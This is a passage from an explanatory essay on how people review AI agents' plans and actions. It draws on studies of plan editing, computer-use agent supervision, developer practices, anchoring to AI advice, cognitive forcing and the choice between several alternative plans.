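He and colleagues also asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The 127 people who could not edit the plans all judged the same ones, so their answers are easy to compare. Their reported trust rates averaged 87% for the three sound plans and also 87% for the three flawed ones.

The researchers count trust as calibrated if a person trusts a plan with the top rating or distrusts one with a lower rating. By this measure, about half of the judgements in every group were calibrated, which is no better than chance. Editing made no difference on average, although the researchers had expected it to make people more critical, as debugging a program might. Across all participants and errands, the correlation between a plan's rating and people's trust in it was only 0.06.

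The researchers think the plans misled people by looking plausible. Each was a neatly numbered list that covered most of the request. One participant, who found planning hard, wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but added that a couple of the plans had clearly needed another look.

The measure is somewhat unfair to the participants, though, because the question was about the outcome but the researchers scored the answers against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan was rated only 3, yet it led to a correct result 78% of the time without help, so someone who trusted it was usually right. Trusting the Japan plan counted as calibrated because it had the top rating, even though the trip came out wrong 94% of the time without help.

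The currency plan, which failed every time nobody edited it, is the clearest case of misplaced trust. Among the people who could not edit it, 80% to 89% said they trusted it, although they had all learned the rule that revealed its fault.

The Japan trip failed for a different reason. The plan was fine, but during execution the assistant had to pick from several itineraries and usually picked one that did not match the request. Nobody could have seen this in the plan. Checking each action significantly raised the success rate, from about 5% to about 23%, but more than three-quarters of the people who could have corrected the choice still ended up with the wrong trip.

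Such failures were common. Of 717 errands with a top-rated plan, 235 ended with a wrong result. In nearly half of these, the assistant chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in nearly half it produced no usable action. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so their failure rate is probably below one in three. The experiment still shows that approving a good plan does not guarantee a good result.

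### Supervising agents on live websites

*Computer-use agents* operate a browser or another program as a person would, by clicking and typing. Their mistakes can have immediate effects outside the person's own files, for example when an agent submits a form or places an order. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise such agents on live websites and compared four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they kept the person involved, and some were built around a plan.

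Strategy affected how often people saw a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they could correct one. Agents took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to stop such actions, once visible, to the same degree.

The harm that gets through depends on how often the agent takes problematic actions and how often people stop them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent takes a problematic action in 20 of 100 tasks and people stop a quarter of these, so 15 get through. If a plan cuts the problematic actions to ten and people still stop only a quarter, seven or eight get through, which halves the harm without any improvement in people's supervision.

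Part of the improvement may have come from people reading the plans and removing the dangerous steps, but an agent might also behave better simply because it has made a plan. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did better on coding tasks when they planned first, with no human involved. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing a reviewed plan with one that the agent writes and follows but shows to nobody.

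According to Chen and colleagues, whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement, and not just on whether they had the right controls. This helps explain the trip to Japan, where everyone in two of the groups could reject the itinerary, but choosing an itinerary looked like just another step. It also fits the pilots who chose to fly between two storms and gave no sign of asking whether the gap might close.

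No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in how much people trusted the agent, and those depended on the context.

### What developers say they do

In experiments, people review a plan because a researcher gives them one. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they do with coding agents at work. Twelve used agents every day, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the group is more experienced with agents and less varied than developers in general.

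Many of the developers put considerable effort into a plan before the agent writes any code. They work out with the agent what the main components should be and how data should flow between them, and they question its choices. One developer described asking why the agent thought two classes (units of code) were necessary. When planning stalls, another writes the central piece of code by hand and gives it to the agent as a starting point. The developers also split large jobs into small ones that they can test separately. They said they do this because changing a design is easier than repairing finished code.

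Once the agent starts, developers mostly stop watching. Few looked at its actions or reasoning as it worked, and those who did only skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is because the jobs are small, so each finishes quickly and the developer can check the result. Developers do notice when an agent runs unusually long, but intervening then often fails. One developer said that an agent corrected midway does not recover, so the only remedy is to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

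Developers do most of their checking after the agent has written the code, and how thoroughly they check depends on what the code is for. One developer reads and approves every line, because colleagues will ask in meetings exactly how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design doesn't matter. For cases in between, Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts. Developers treat a good plan as a sign that the work is good, take passing tests as proof that the code is correct, skim for anything odd, and trust the agent on subjects they don't know.

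Several developers use the plan again when they judge the finished work, which makes plan review more important than it looks. One said they just look at the plan, mention anything that seems wrong, and do not care what the agent does in between. This works only if the agent sticks to the plan and carries it out correctly. The older assistant in the study by He and colleagues often did not. Interviews cannot establish how often current coding agents depart from an approved plan.

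The last shortcut is worrying for a different reason. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust an AI, the developers who take this shortcut rely on the agent most where they are least able to judge it. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another has to trust the agent about unfamiliar code libraries.

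### Developers and alternatives

When the interviewed developers mentioned other possible solutions, they mostly wanted to rule them out. One had learned that a problem can have thousands of solutions and that an agent left alone will switch between them, forgetting in one part of the project what it decided in another. Another tells the agent which approach is correct whenever there are several.

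A developer who chooses an approach before the agent proposes anything may be committing early without comparing alternatives, or may be relying on a comparison they made years ago on a similar project. The interviews do not distinguish between the two. Someone who has built ten online shops would waste time by comparing caches with indexes afresh for each one.

One developer sought reassurance by giving the same prompt to two different agents, and felt more confident in the result if their answers were similar. This may catch a mistake that only one agent makes, but it is a poor way to find a better approach, since two models that learned from much of the same code could easily propose the same second-best solution.

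Developers have also used agents to explore more options. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed what four prominent early users, Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison, had published about their work in 2025. These developers might have an agent brainstorm alternatives, or have it build rough versions of several approaches and keep the most promising. They chose a program's overall structure and technology themselves.

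Developers can compare approaches better by building a rough version of each than by reading several plans. A developer choosing between an index and a cache can build both and measure how fast the page loads with each, which they couldn't learn from a list of steps. This approach became practical only because an agent can produce a throwaway version quickly.

Ververs and colleagues chose these four for their reputation and for the quality and candour of their writing, so the four illustrate what skilled people can do with an agent, not what most people do. In 2026 the researchers also surveyed a broader group of developers and found that people were still accountable for the result and agents still had a supporting role, but in much more of the work.

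### Reviewing the whole plan, each action or both

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a guide based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes three ways to oversee an agent. People can steer it before it starts by setting its task and limits, monitor it while it works, or audit its actions afterwards. Data & Society considers each necessary but limited. Reviewing a plan is a form of steering, and approving each action is a demanding form of monitoring.

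Editing an assistant's plan and checking its actions fix different mistakes, so neither can replace the other. All 64 people who could check the actions but not edit the plan failed at the currency exchange task, because they could correct an action but could not add the missing one. Editing the plan did not help with the trip to Japan, because the wrong choice came after the planning stage.

A missing step or a doubtful approach is easiest to notice in the plan, where the reviewer can see all the steps together. If the developer in the web shop caching example approved the agent's edits one at a time instead, she would see a sensible function for storing orders, then a sensible change to the page, and so on. No single edit would be the right moment to ask whether the shop needs a cache, and by the third or fourth, she would have to throw away work to change course.

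Other errors appear only when the agent acts. A plan might include "pay the outstanding balance", but the reviewer cannot check the account number until the agent has filled it in. On the web, an agent also reaches pages that nobody had seen when it made the plan. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covers human oversight of agents on manipulative pages. A booking site might add travel insurance unless the customer unticks a box. The plan would contain only "book the flight", so a reviewer approving it would have no way of knowing about the box.

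Both kinds of review take attention. In He and colleagues' experiment, taking part in planning made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating, while taking part in execution required more effort. The researchers paid people who did both for ten minutes beyond the estimated 30. In the spreadsheet study, planning added about a minute and a half to a task of under nine minutes, even though it reduced later corrections.

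The effort of reviewing a plan depends mainly on its length, which its designer can limit, while the effort of approving actions grows with every action the agent takes. If the five-step caching plan turned into 60 edits and commands, and the developer spent ten seconds on each, she would need ten minutes to approve them all, though nearly all would be harmless. Developers already skip live monitoring when jobs are small, and they probably would not pay close attention to the 45th approval in a large one.

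A sensible compromise is for reviewers to check the whole plan's approach and look for missing steps. After that, they would review only the actions that are hard to undo or that require the agent to make a choice the plan left open, such as which itinerary to book. The agent would have to present that choice as a decision and show the user's request next to it, since most people who could have rejected the wrong trip to Japan did not. Reviewers should also be able to return to the plan when an action reveals a fault in it.

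Nobody has shown that this compromise works better than the alternatives. It fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that oversight should show people the important decisions in time to act on them, and that more involvement is not always better. In the study by He and colleagues, participants who could intervene at both stages did best on average, with 56% of errands correct, compared with 54% for those who could not intervene at all. This small difference could easily be due to chance, and the first group had to check every action instead of a selected few.

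### Whether anyone looked for a better plan

None of these three experiments directly measured whether reviewers searched for alternatives. He and colleagues compared each result with a correct sequence of actions, so participants could repair a plan, but there was no better approach for them to find. Chen and colleagues looked at problematic actions, whether people managed to intervene, and attitudes such as trust. If an agent booked a needlessly expensive flight exactly as planned, that might not count as a problematic action.

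Kumar and colleagues came closest to measuring whether people consider alternatives. They asked participants which mode made it easier to explore many different ideas, designs or outcomes. Participants leaned towards plan mode, though the nine who stated the most requirements at the outset found exploring easier without a plan. Participants raised about as many new requirements in plan mode (6.5 on average) as in act mode (6.4), and ended up with similar workbooks. This suggests that people's impression of having explored widely is weak evidence that they did.

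Counting the requirements participants raise also doesn't show whether they considered alternatives. A participant who adds a savings target and a chart to her budget has raised two requirements but is still working with one plan. To measure exploration, the researchers would have needed to record whether she considered a different way of budgeting, such as dividing her income into fixed shares instead of tracking every expense.

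The format of the plans did little to help people with this. Neither Kumar and colleagues' short plans nor He and colleagues' more detailed ones had a place for approaches the AI had considered and rejected, or for its reasons. If the agent in the web shop had weighed an index against a cache before proposing the cache, a plan in either format would not have shown the developer that it had done so.

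## Whether the reviewer should think first or see the AI's plan first

An agent's plan usually contains one approach, but the reviewer may think of another. Before the web shop developer opens the five-step caching plan, she could spend two minutes writing down why she thinks the order page is slow. If she writes "the database search probably takes too long", she will notice that none of the agent's steps changes the search, and she can ask why. She may never think about the search if she opens the plan first.

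Thinking first can also go wrong, because she may commit early to her own idea. If that idea is a cache, the agent's plan will only seem to confirm it. If her guess about the search is wrong, she might defend it against a correct plan because it is hers.

The best argument for seeing the plan first is that the agent has read the code and she may not have. Her own guess at a plan takes time and may be of little use, especially in an unfamiliar project. She can also learn from the agent's plan. Step 4, on clearing stored lists, shows her that out-of-date orders are a risk. And if the agent's plans are usually better than hers, staying close to them helps.

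The best argument for thinking first is that the reviewer can still read the plan afterward, but once she has read it, she cannot find out what she would have thought without it. Her view is also most useful on matters the agent knows little about, such as what customers complain about or who will have to maintain a new service.

### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI estimated the likelihood of each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers before revealing the AI's, and could then revise their own.

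When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output first marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The effect is clearer near the 60% cut-off for flagging. Radiologists who saw the AI first marked 20% of the findings it rated just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. They hardly used the AI, so their 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the X-rays. The red triangle that flags a finding probably explains most of the other group's additional 13 points.

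The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they revised about one answer in 20. This protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also gained little from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and they cite older research on how hard people find it to reverse a decision.

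The final answers were 91% accurate for people who saw the AI first and 90% for people who answered first, while the AI alone scored 94%. These figures are not very informative because only about 7% of the findings were present, so someone who ticked nothing would have scored 93%.

It is more informative to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, as Rastogi and colleagues do in their analysis of time and anchoring. If *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then:

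overall accuracy = a × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

For the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute, those who saw the AI first were 96% accurate when it was right and 62% when it was wrong. Those who answered first scored 94% and 66%. The two orders give the same overall accuracy when:

96a + 62(1 − a) = 94a + 66(1 − a), which gives a = 2/3

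On these numbers, seeing the AI's answer first is better if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. That threshold is very uncertain, because the differences are only a few points and the groups were small. The reasoning is still useful for plans, because an agent can be right about one question far more often than about another. For example, perhaps 95% of its plans would work, but only half would be the best available. The developer might then be better off seeing the plan first if she only wants something that works, and thinking first if she wants to know whether there is a better approach.

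Order mattered less for serious findings. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, 67% of radiologists who saw the AI's answer first and 65% of those who gave their own answer first marked the finding as present. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder when a mistake would be dangerous, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results.

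Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not take longer. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and felt that it slowed them down. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they saw something the AI had not flagged (6% compared with 11%). So the radiologists who saw the AI first were more influenced by it, but they were also more inclined to check when they disagreed with it.

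Earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which predicting first slightly improved accuracy and another in which the order made no detectable difference.

### Measuring how far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much a piece of advice changed it. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

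Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An AI says 60%, and she settles on 50%. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

The weight measures how much the advice influenced her, not whether it made her more accurate. Her weight is 0.5 whatever the true figure is. If the true figure is 50%, the advice led her to the right answer. If it is 40%, the advice moved her away from a correct estimate, and if it is 60%, she should have moved further. Moving halfway is often sensible, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates tends to be more accurate than either one.

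*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second limit.

The mean weight was 0.51, but the researchers calculated it with a variant of the usual formula. The variant divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still separating them from the AI's estimate. In the example above, both versions give 0.5. But if the pathologist had moved away from the AI's advice, from 40% to 30%, the usual formula would give −0.5 and the variant 0.25. The variant therefore counts any change as some influence, including changes that people would have made anyway when they saw an image again after two weeks. The study had no group that repeated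 the task unaided, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.51 came from the AI. A second analysis that kept the direction of each change gave a similar result, with a weight of 0.44 on the AI's estimate and 0.55 on the expert's own, but it also cannot fully separate the AI's influence from the effect of seeing the image again.

Time pressure raised the mean weight from 0.48 to 0.54, but it did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. In the overturned cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points without it, though there were too few cases to be sure of the difference.

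The 38 overturned judgements are about 7% of the 560 estimates made with the AI. Those 560 include images for which the AI was right or the expert's first judgement was already wrong, so the chance that an expert with a correct view follows wrong advice must be higher than 7%. Correct advice corrected a wrong first judgement in 29 cases. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, but it reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. Whether the advice helped depends on whether a patient needs an accurate percentage or only an estimate on the right side of a threshold.

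The experts followed good advice more than bad advice. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this gap would probably appear without any advice, since people tend to improve a poor estimate when they reconsider it. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

### Why a plan has no weight of advice

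The formula needs a scale with a halfway point, and there is none between an index and a cache. The developer could use both, but that would be a third plan, with the upkeep of a cache and perhaps no benefit over the index alone. Counting how many of the agent's steps she keeps does not solve the problem, because she could keep four of the five and change the one that matters most, or rewrite all five and still end up with a cache.

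The measure does work for numbers inside a plan. If she would have kept stored order lists for 10 minutes, the agent suggests 60, and she chooses 35, the weight is 0.5. But that weight covers only a detail of the caching plan. For the approach itself, a researcher can record which class of plans she favoured before and after reading the agent's proposal, and whether she kept her own, switched to the agent's or moved to another. If she and the agent both started with a cache, the record cannot show whether the proposal influenced her, just as the formula cannot be calculated when the advice equals the initial answer.

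### Does more time help people move away from the AI's answer?

A reviewer who has already seen the plan could still try to form her own view by spending more time on it. Rastogi and colleagues tested a simple version of this in 2020. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class. They could see an AI's prediction and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. The researchers had reversed some of the AI's correct predictions to create errors that a trained participant should be able to spot.

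People disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had. This suggests that extra time helps people use knowledge they already have. A developer who knows how databases work may think of an index if she has more time to review the caching plan, but more time will not help someone who has never heard of indexes.

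The benefit was less clear in a second experiment with 479 people, in which the AI was right 60% of the time. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. This group did no better overall than groups whose time did not depend on the AI's confidence. Another group had the same time limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, this group was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI help. No group saw the confidence label without the changing time limits, so the label may have caused most of the improvement.

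People who never saw the AI's predictions were right 61.8% of the time on those same low-confidence errors. People who had just as long but saw the AI's wrong answer were right only 37.5% of the time, or 43.8% when they also saw the confidence label. This is a good reason to think before looking, because even a fairly generous amount of time afterwards did not undo the effect of the wrong answer. Over all the students, though, every group was right 61% to 62% of the time, since the AI's correct answers helped about as much as its mistakes hurt.

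### Making people think before they accept an answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right for three-quarters of the meals. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient, much like a plan whose steps follow sensibly from a wrong diagnosis.

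Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and with no AI at all:

| Share of correct choices | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
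| Ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Whole replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who accepted its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. The share who accepted the whole replacement fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI.

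Overall accuracy did not improve either. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% under cognitive forcing. By the same reasoning as for the radiologists, a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right cancel out if the AI is right about 79% of the time. This AI was right 75% of the time, which is close to that break-even point.

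The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment supports making people pause but does not show that writing down an answer is better than waiting 30 seconds.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale) than the designs that showed the AI's suggestion immediately (2.64). When the AI was wrong, people did best with the AI-assisted designs they liked and trusted least. This is a practical problem for plan mode because developers can turn off a feature that annoys them.

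Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited from cognitive forcing, using a short questionnaire about *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys demanding thought. People who scored above the median gained more. They accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 57% of the time instead of 77%, while the drop from 50% to 37% among the others was not statistically significant. But both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for the rest. They differed more clearly on the whole replacement, where only the high scorers improved significantly. High scorers also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the other half's ratings hardly changed.

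### Thinking first about a plan

For a plan, the simplest form of thinking first is to write down the goal, the constraints and one rough approach before opening it. The developer's note might read:

- Goal: order history loads in under a second.
- Constraints: delivery status is never out of date, and there is no new service to run.
- Guess: the database search is slow. If it takes less than a second, the cause is something else.

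The constraints are probably the most valuable part. "No new service" rules out step 1 of the caching plan, and the developer can write it without favouring any approach. Her guess is riskier because she may become attached to it, so it should be short and include a test that would prove it wrong. A one-line guess should be easier to give up than the radiologists' conclusions, since they had worked through 33 possible findings before they saw the AI's output, but this is an inference from a very different task.

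She can give the agent her goal and constraints, which should improve its plan, but it is better to leave out her guess. If she says she suspects the database, the agent may well build its plan around that, and its agreement will then be weak evidence that she is right.

The agent could also reveal its plan in stages. The developer would first see what the agent thinks is making the page slow and its evidence for that. After responding, she would see the proposed approach, and then the five steps. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes came from misidentifying the problem. A reviewer could catch a mistake like that in the first stage, before a detailed solution makes the diagnosis look settled. The drawback is that she would have to reopen stages she had already approved if she later changed her mind.

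An interface could also impose a delay before it shows the plan. Coding agents often need some time to read a project anyway, so a tool could ask for the developer's note during that wait without adding much delay. A delay after the plan appears is less promising because, in the larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time alone did little to help people who could already see the AI's wrong answer.

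Cognitive forcing isn't worth the effort for a small change such as renaming a button. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For plans, those would include changes that are hard to undo and projects the reviewer knows well enough to have a useful opinion.

The evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from single judgements:

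| Method | Tested on single judgements | Tested on whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| Give an answer before seeing the AI's | Yes, by Fogliato and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues | Only indirectly, with pilots |
| Write down the goal and constraints | Not in these experiments | Not in these experiments |
| Reveal the AI's reasoning in stages | Not in these experiments | Not in these experiments |
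| Wait before seeing the AI's answer | Yes, by Buçinca and colleagues | Not in these experiments |
| Take longer after seeing it | Yes, by Rastogi and colleagues | Not in these experiments |

The indirect evidence comes from the pilots who sketched their own routes. They never received a computer's route to compare with their own, so we can't tell from their results whether a reviewer who has made a plan would abandon it for a better one.

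## Putting alternatives in front of the reviewer

A developer who has noted her goal, her constraints and a guess that the database search is slow can compare the agent's five caching steps with her notes. But her guess is only one sentence, which is hard to compare with a plan. She could turn it into a plan herself, ask the agent for a second plan, or send the same request to a different company's agent. She could also ask the agent why it chose a cache over an index, or have it ask her questions before it plans anything.

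If the reviewer forms her own idea before reading the plan, the agent doesn't influence it. But forming one takes effort, and the result can be poor. In Case 3 of the storm experiment by Layton and colleagues, one pilot who had to sketch his own route went east around the entire storm area. He avoided the dangerous gap between two storms, but used 24% more fuel than he would have on the western route. Getting alternatives from a machine takes much less effort, but they need to be really different from the original plan.

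### Telling alternatives from variations

An agent asked for three ways to speed up the order page might return three caching plans that use different caching services. One way to detect this is to measure the share of steps that two plans do not have in common:

distance = 1 − (number of steps in both plans) / (number of steps in either plan)

The plans {a,b,c,d} and {a,b,c,e} share three of their five distinct steps, so their distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The plans {a,b,c,d} and {a,f,g,h} share one of seven, so their distance is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Identical plans have a distance of 0, and plans with no steps in common have a distance of 1.

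The measure ignores order, so a plan that backs up a database before a risky change scores the same as one that backs it up afterwards. It also gives every step equal weight. Suppose a plan copies old orders to an archive, deletes them from the main table and tests the page. A plan that skips the copying is only 0.33 away from the original, but it destroys the shop's records. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded steps are the same, and splitting one step into two changes the distance without changing the work.

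Most importantly, the measure can't identify classes of alternatives. If switching to a different caching service means rewriting the first four steps of the caching plan, the two versions share only one of nine distinct steps and are 0.89 apart, even though both keep ready-made results in memory.

A better test of whether plans are real alternatives is whether they would fail for different reasons. If customers must never see an out-of-date order, every caching plan is risky, but the index is not. If most of the eight seconds is spent fetching delivery statuses from a courier, the index won't help, but a cache still could. The distance between plans is useful for removing near-duplicates because a program can calculate it, but the reviewer has to judge the plans that remain.

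### Plans that stand or fall together

Shared reasons for failure also limit how much several plans can help. Suppose each plan has a 0.6 chance of being sound. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

If all three plans depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 0.6. If a shared assumption determines whether they all succeed or all fail half the time, and the plans are independent otherwise, the chance is 0.768.

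Three plans that an agent writes in one conversation are unlikely to be independent, because they probably rest on the same diagnosis. Starting a new conversation for each plan removes some of the dependence. Using another company's model may remove more, though probably not all of it. The developer can also make the plans differ by telling one agent not to add a service and another not to touch the database.

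A sound plan on the screen is no use unless she recognises it. If she picks one of the three independent plans at random, her chance of a sound one is 0.6 again. All three are sound in 21.6% of cases, and in another 72% the set is mixed. If *q* is how often she picks a sound plan from a mixed set, then:

chance of choosing a sound plan = 0.216 + 0.72*q*

With a *q* of 0.8, her chance is 0.79. She gains only if *q* is above about 0.53. If she tends to pick the longest and most polished plan, and that plan is often the unsound one, she would do better with a single plan.

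### When a short list beats a single answer

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) works out mathematically when a person and an algorithm choose better together than separately. The aim is to end up with the best of *n* options, but both make mistakes in ranking them. The algorithm shows its top *k* options to the person, who takes the one she ranks highest. The algorithm effectively decides alone when *k* is 1, and the person does when *k* equals *n*.

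Their proofs use the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings:

probability of a ranking ∝ e^(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

A higher φ means a more accurate ranking. With three options and a φ of 1, the person and the algorithm would each pick the best option 66.5% of the time on their own. If the algorithm shows its top two and the person chooses between them, the formula gives a 69.3% chance that she picks the best option. Accuracy rises because the algorithm sometimes removes an option she would have wrongly preferred, and she sometimes corrects its order. Donahue and colleagues prove that showing two options always helps if both sides are equally accurate and rank independently.

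The result reverses under full anchoring, when the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and adds her own random errors to it. Showing her several options is then always worse than letting the algorithm decide, however accurate either of them is. She contributes no knowledge of her own, so when she departs from the algorithm's ranking, she is more likely to replace a correct choice than to fix a wrong one. In the same example, success falls to 55.2%.

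Donahue and colleagues found in simulations that, with partial anchoring, a human and an AI could still do better together than either could alone, but only if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. This is a reason to show plans in random order without marking one as recommended, and to have the reviewer think about the problem before seeing them.

In the model, a reviewer who knows less than the agent can also make the final choice worse. Suppose the algorithm alone would find the best of three options 74% of the time, and the person alone 67%. If the person chooses from the algorithm's top two, the pair finds the best option 71% of the time, which is worse than the algorithm alone. If the two accuracies are swapped, the person does very slightly better choosing from the algorithm's top two than deciding alone.

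Unlike the person in the model, who has to choose from what the algorithm shows, the developer can type in an alternative of her own.

### How many plans to ask for

A person can also make a list more useful by saying more about what she wants. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, modelled this trade-off for an AI shopping assistant. The shopper describes her preferences, the assistant shows her several products, and she takes the one that suits her best:

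payoff = fit of the chosen product − cost of explaining − cost of searching

The less the user explains about what she wants, the more products the assistant has to show. If she leaves two features open and each comes in three versions, the assistant has to show nine products to cover every combination.

The best balance depends on how the assistant picks products. Dong and colleagues expect a generative AI, by default, to draw them at random according to how likely each is to be her favourite. If it does, combining some explaining with several recommendations can be best. If designers can tune the assistant to follow her description more closely, and products have many features, the best policy is to rely entirely on explaining or entirely on searching, whichever takes less effort.

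In one example with 15 features, Dong and colleagues arrive at 15 recommendations, though this is a rough figure, since their growth formula, e^(0.15 × 15), gives between nine and ten. Fifteen plans would be far too many for a reviewer. Their search cost rises with the logarithm of the number of products, so going from eight to 16 adds no more than going from one to two. That assumption may suit headphones, which a shopper can dismiss at a glance, but 16 plans take roughly 16 times as long to read as one.

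The trade-off does apply to plans. If the developer hasn't said whether the shop can run a new service or whether orders may be a few minutes out of date, an agent would need four plans to cover the combinations. Each question she answers in advance halves that number.

### The best plan of each class

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could find the best route in each class, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and let the pilot choose. They expected this to keep pilots involved, because pilots would have to look at the weather to decide and might then consider which route would be safer if the forecast was wrong. They called the idea speculation and did not test it.

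Case 3 provides a good argument for having the computer show alternatives. One pilot gave up on going west because of turbulence, but he had sketched only one western route. Another pilot found moderate turbulence on one leg of his own western route, raised the altitude there and later chose that route. The first pilot had rejected all western routes because of one he hadn't refined. A computer that showed him the best western route would have given going west a fairer chance.

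The same could happen to the developer. If she quickly sketches an index plan and the agent points out that it would slow new orders, she may drop the idea, although a better index might avoid most of the slowdown. A fair comparison needs the same amount of work on both plans.

However, seeing a route from each class may not be enough. Most of the pilots in Case 3 who accepted the poor automatic route already had a route from another class on screen.

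The method also requires someone to define the classes, which is harder for a slow web page than for a map, where north and south are obvious. One practical approach is to ask a coding agent for two or three plans, each based on a different explanation of why the page is slow, with a sentence on when each would be the best choice. That sentence helps expose plans added only as filler. An agent that has already settled on a cache can easily add two plans that nobody would pick, but it will struggle to describe a realistic shop that should prefer them.

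### Second opinions and panels of AIs

More experiments have tested extra advice on simple judgements. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that judged 15 of the 20 reviews correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another person's answer. Those who did accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its correct ones. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, and they took longer to decide.

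As in the meal experiment, the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a one-point rise in the rate of rejecting correct answers cancelled out the benefit of a three-point fall in the rate of accepting wrong ones. A second experiment with 516 people had similar results whether the second opinion was labelled as coming from a person or another AI.

In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. They chose to ask, so they may have been more careful to begin with, although Lu and colleagues compared them with similar people who didn't have the option.

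*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) compared advice from one, three and five AIs. In the main study, 260 people predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. They answered first, read each AI's prediction and reasons in turn, and then gave a final answer. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of the cases.

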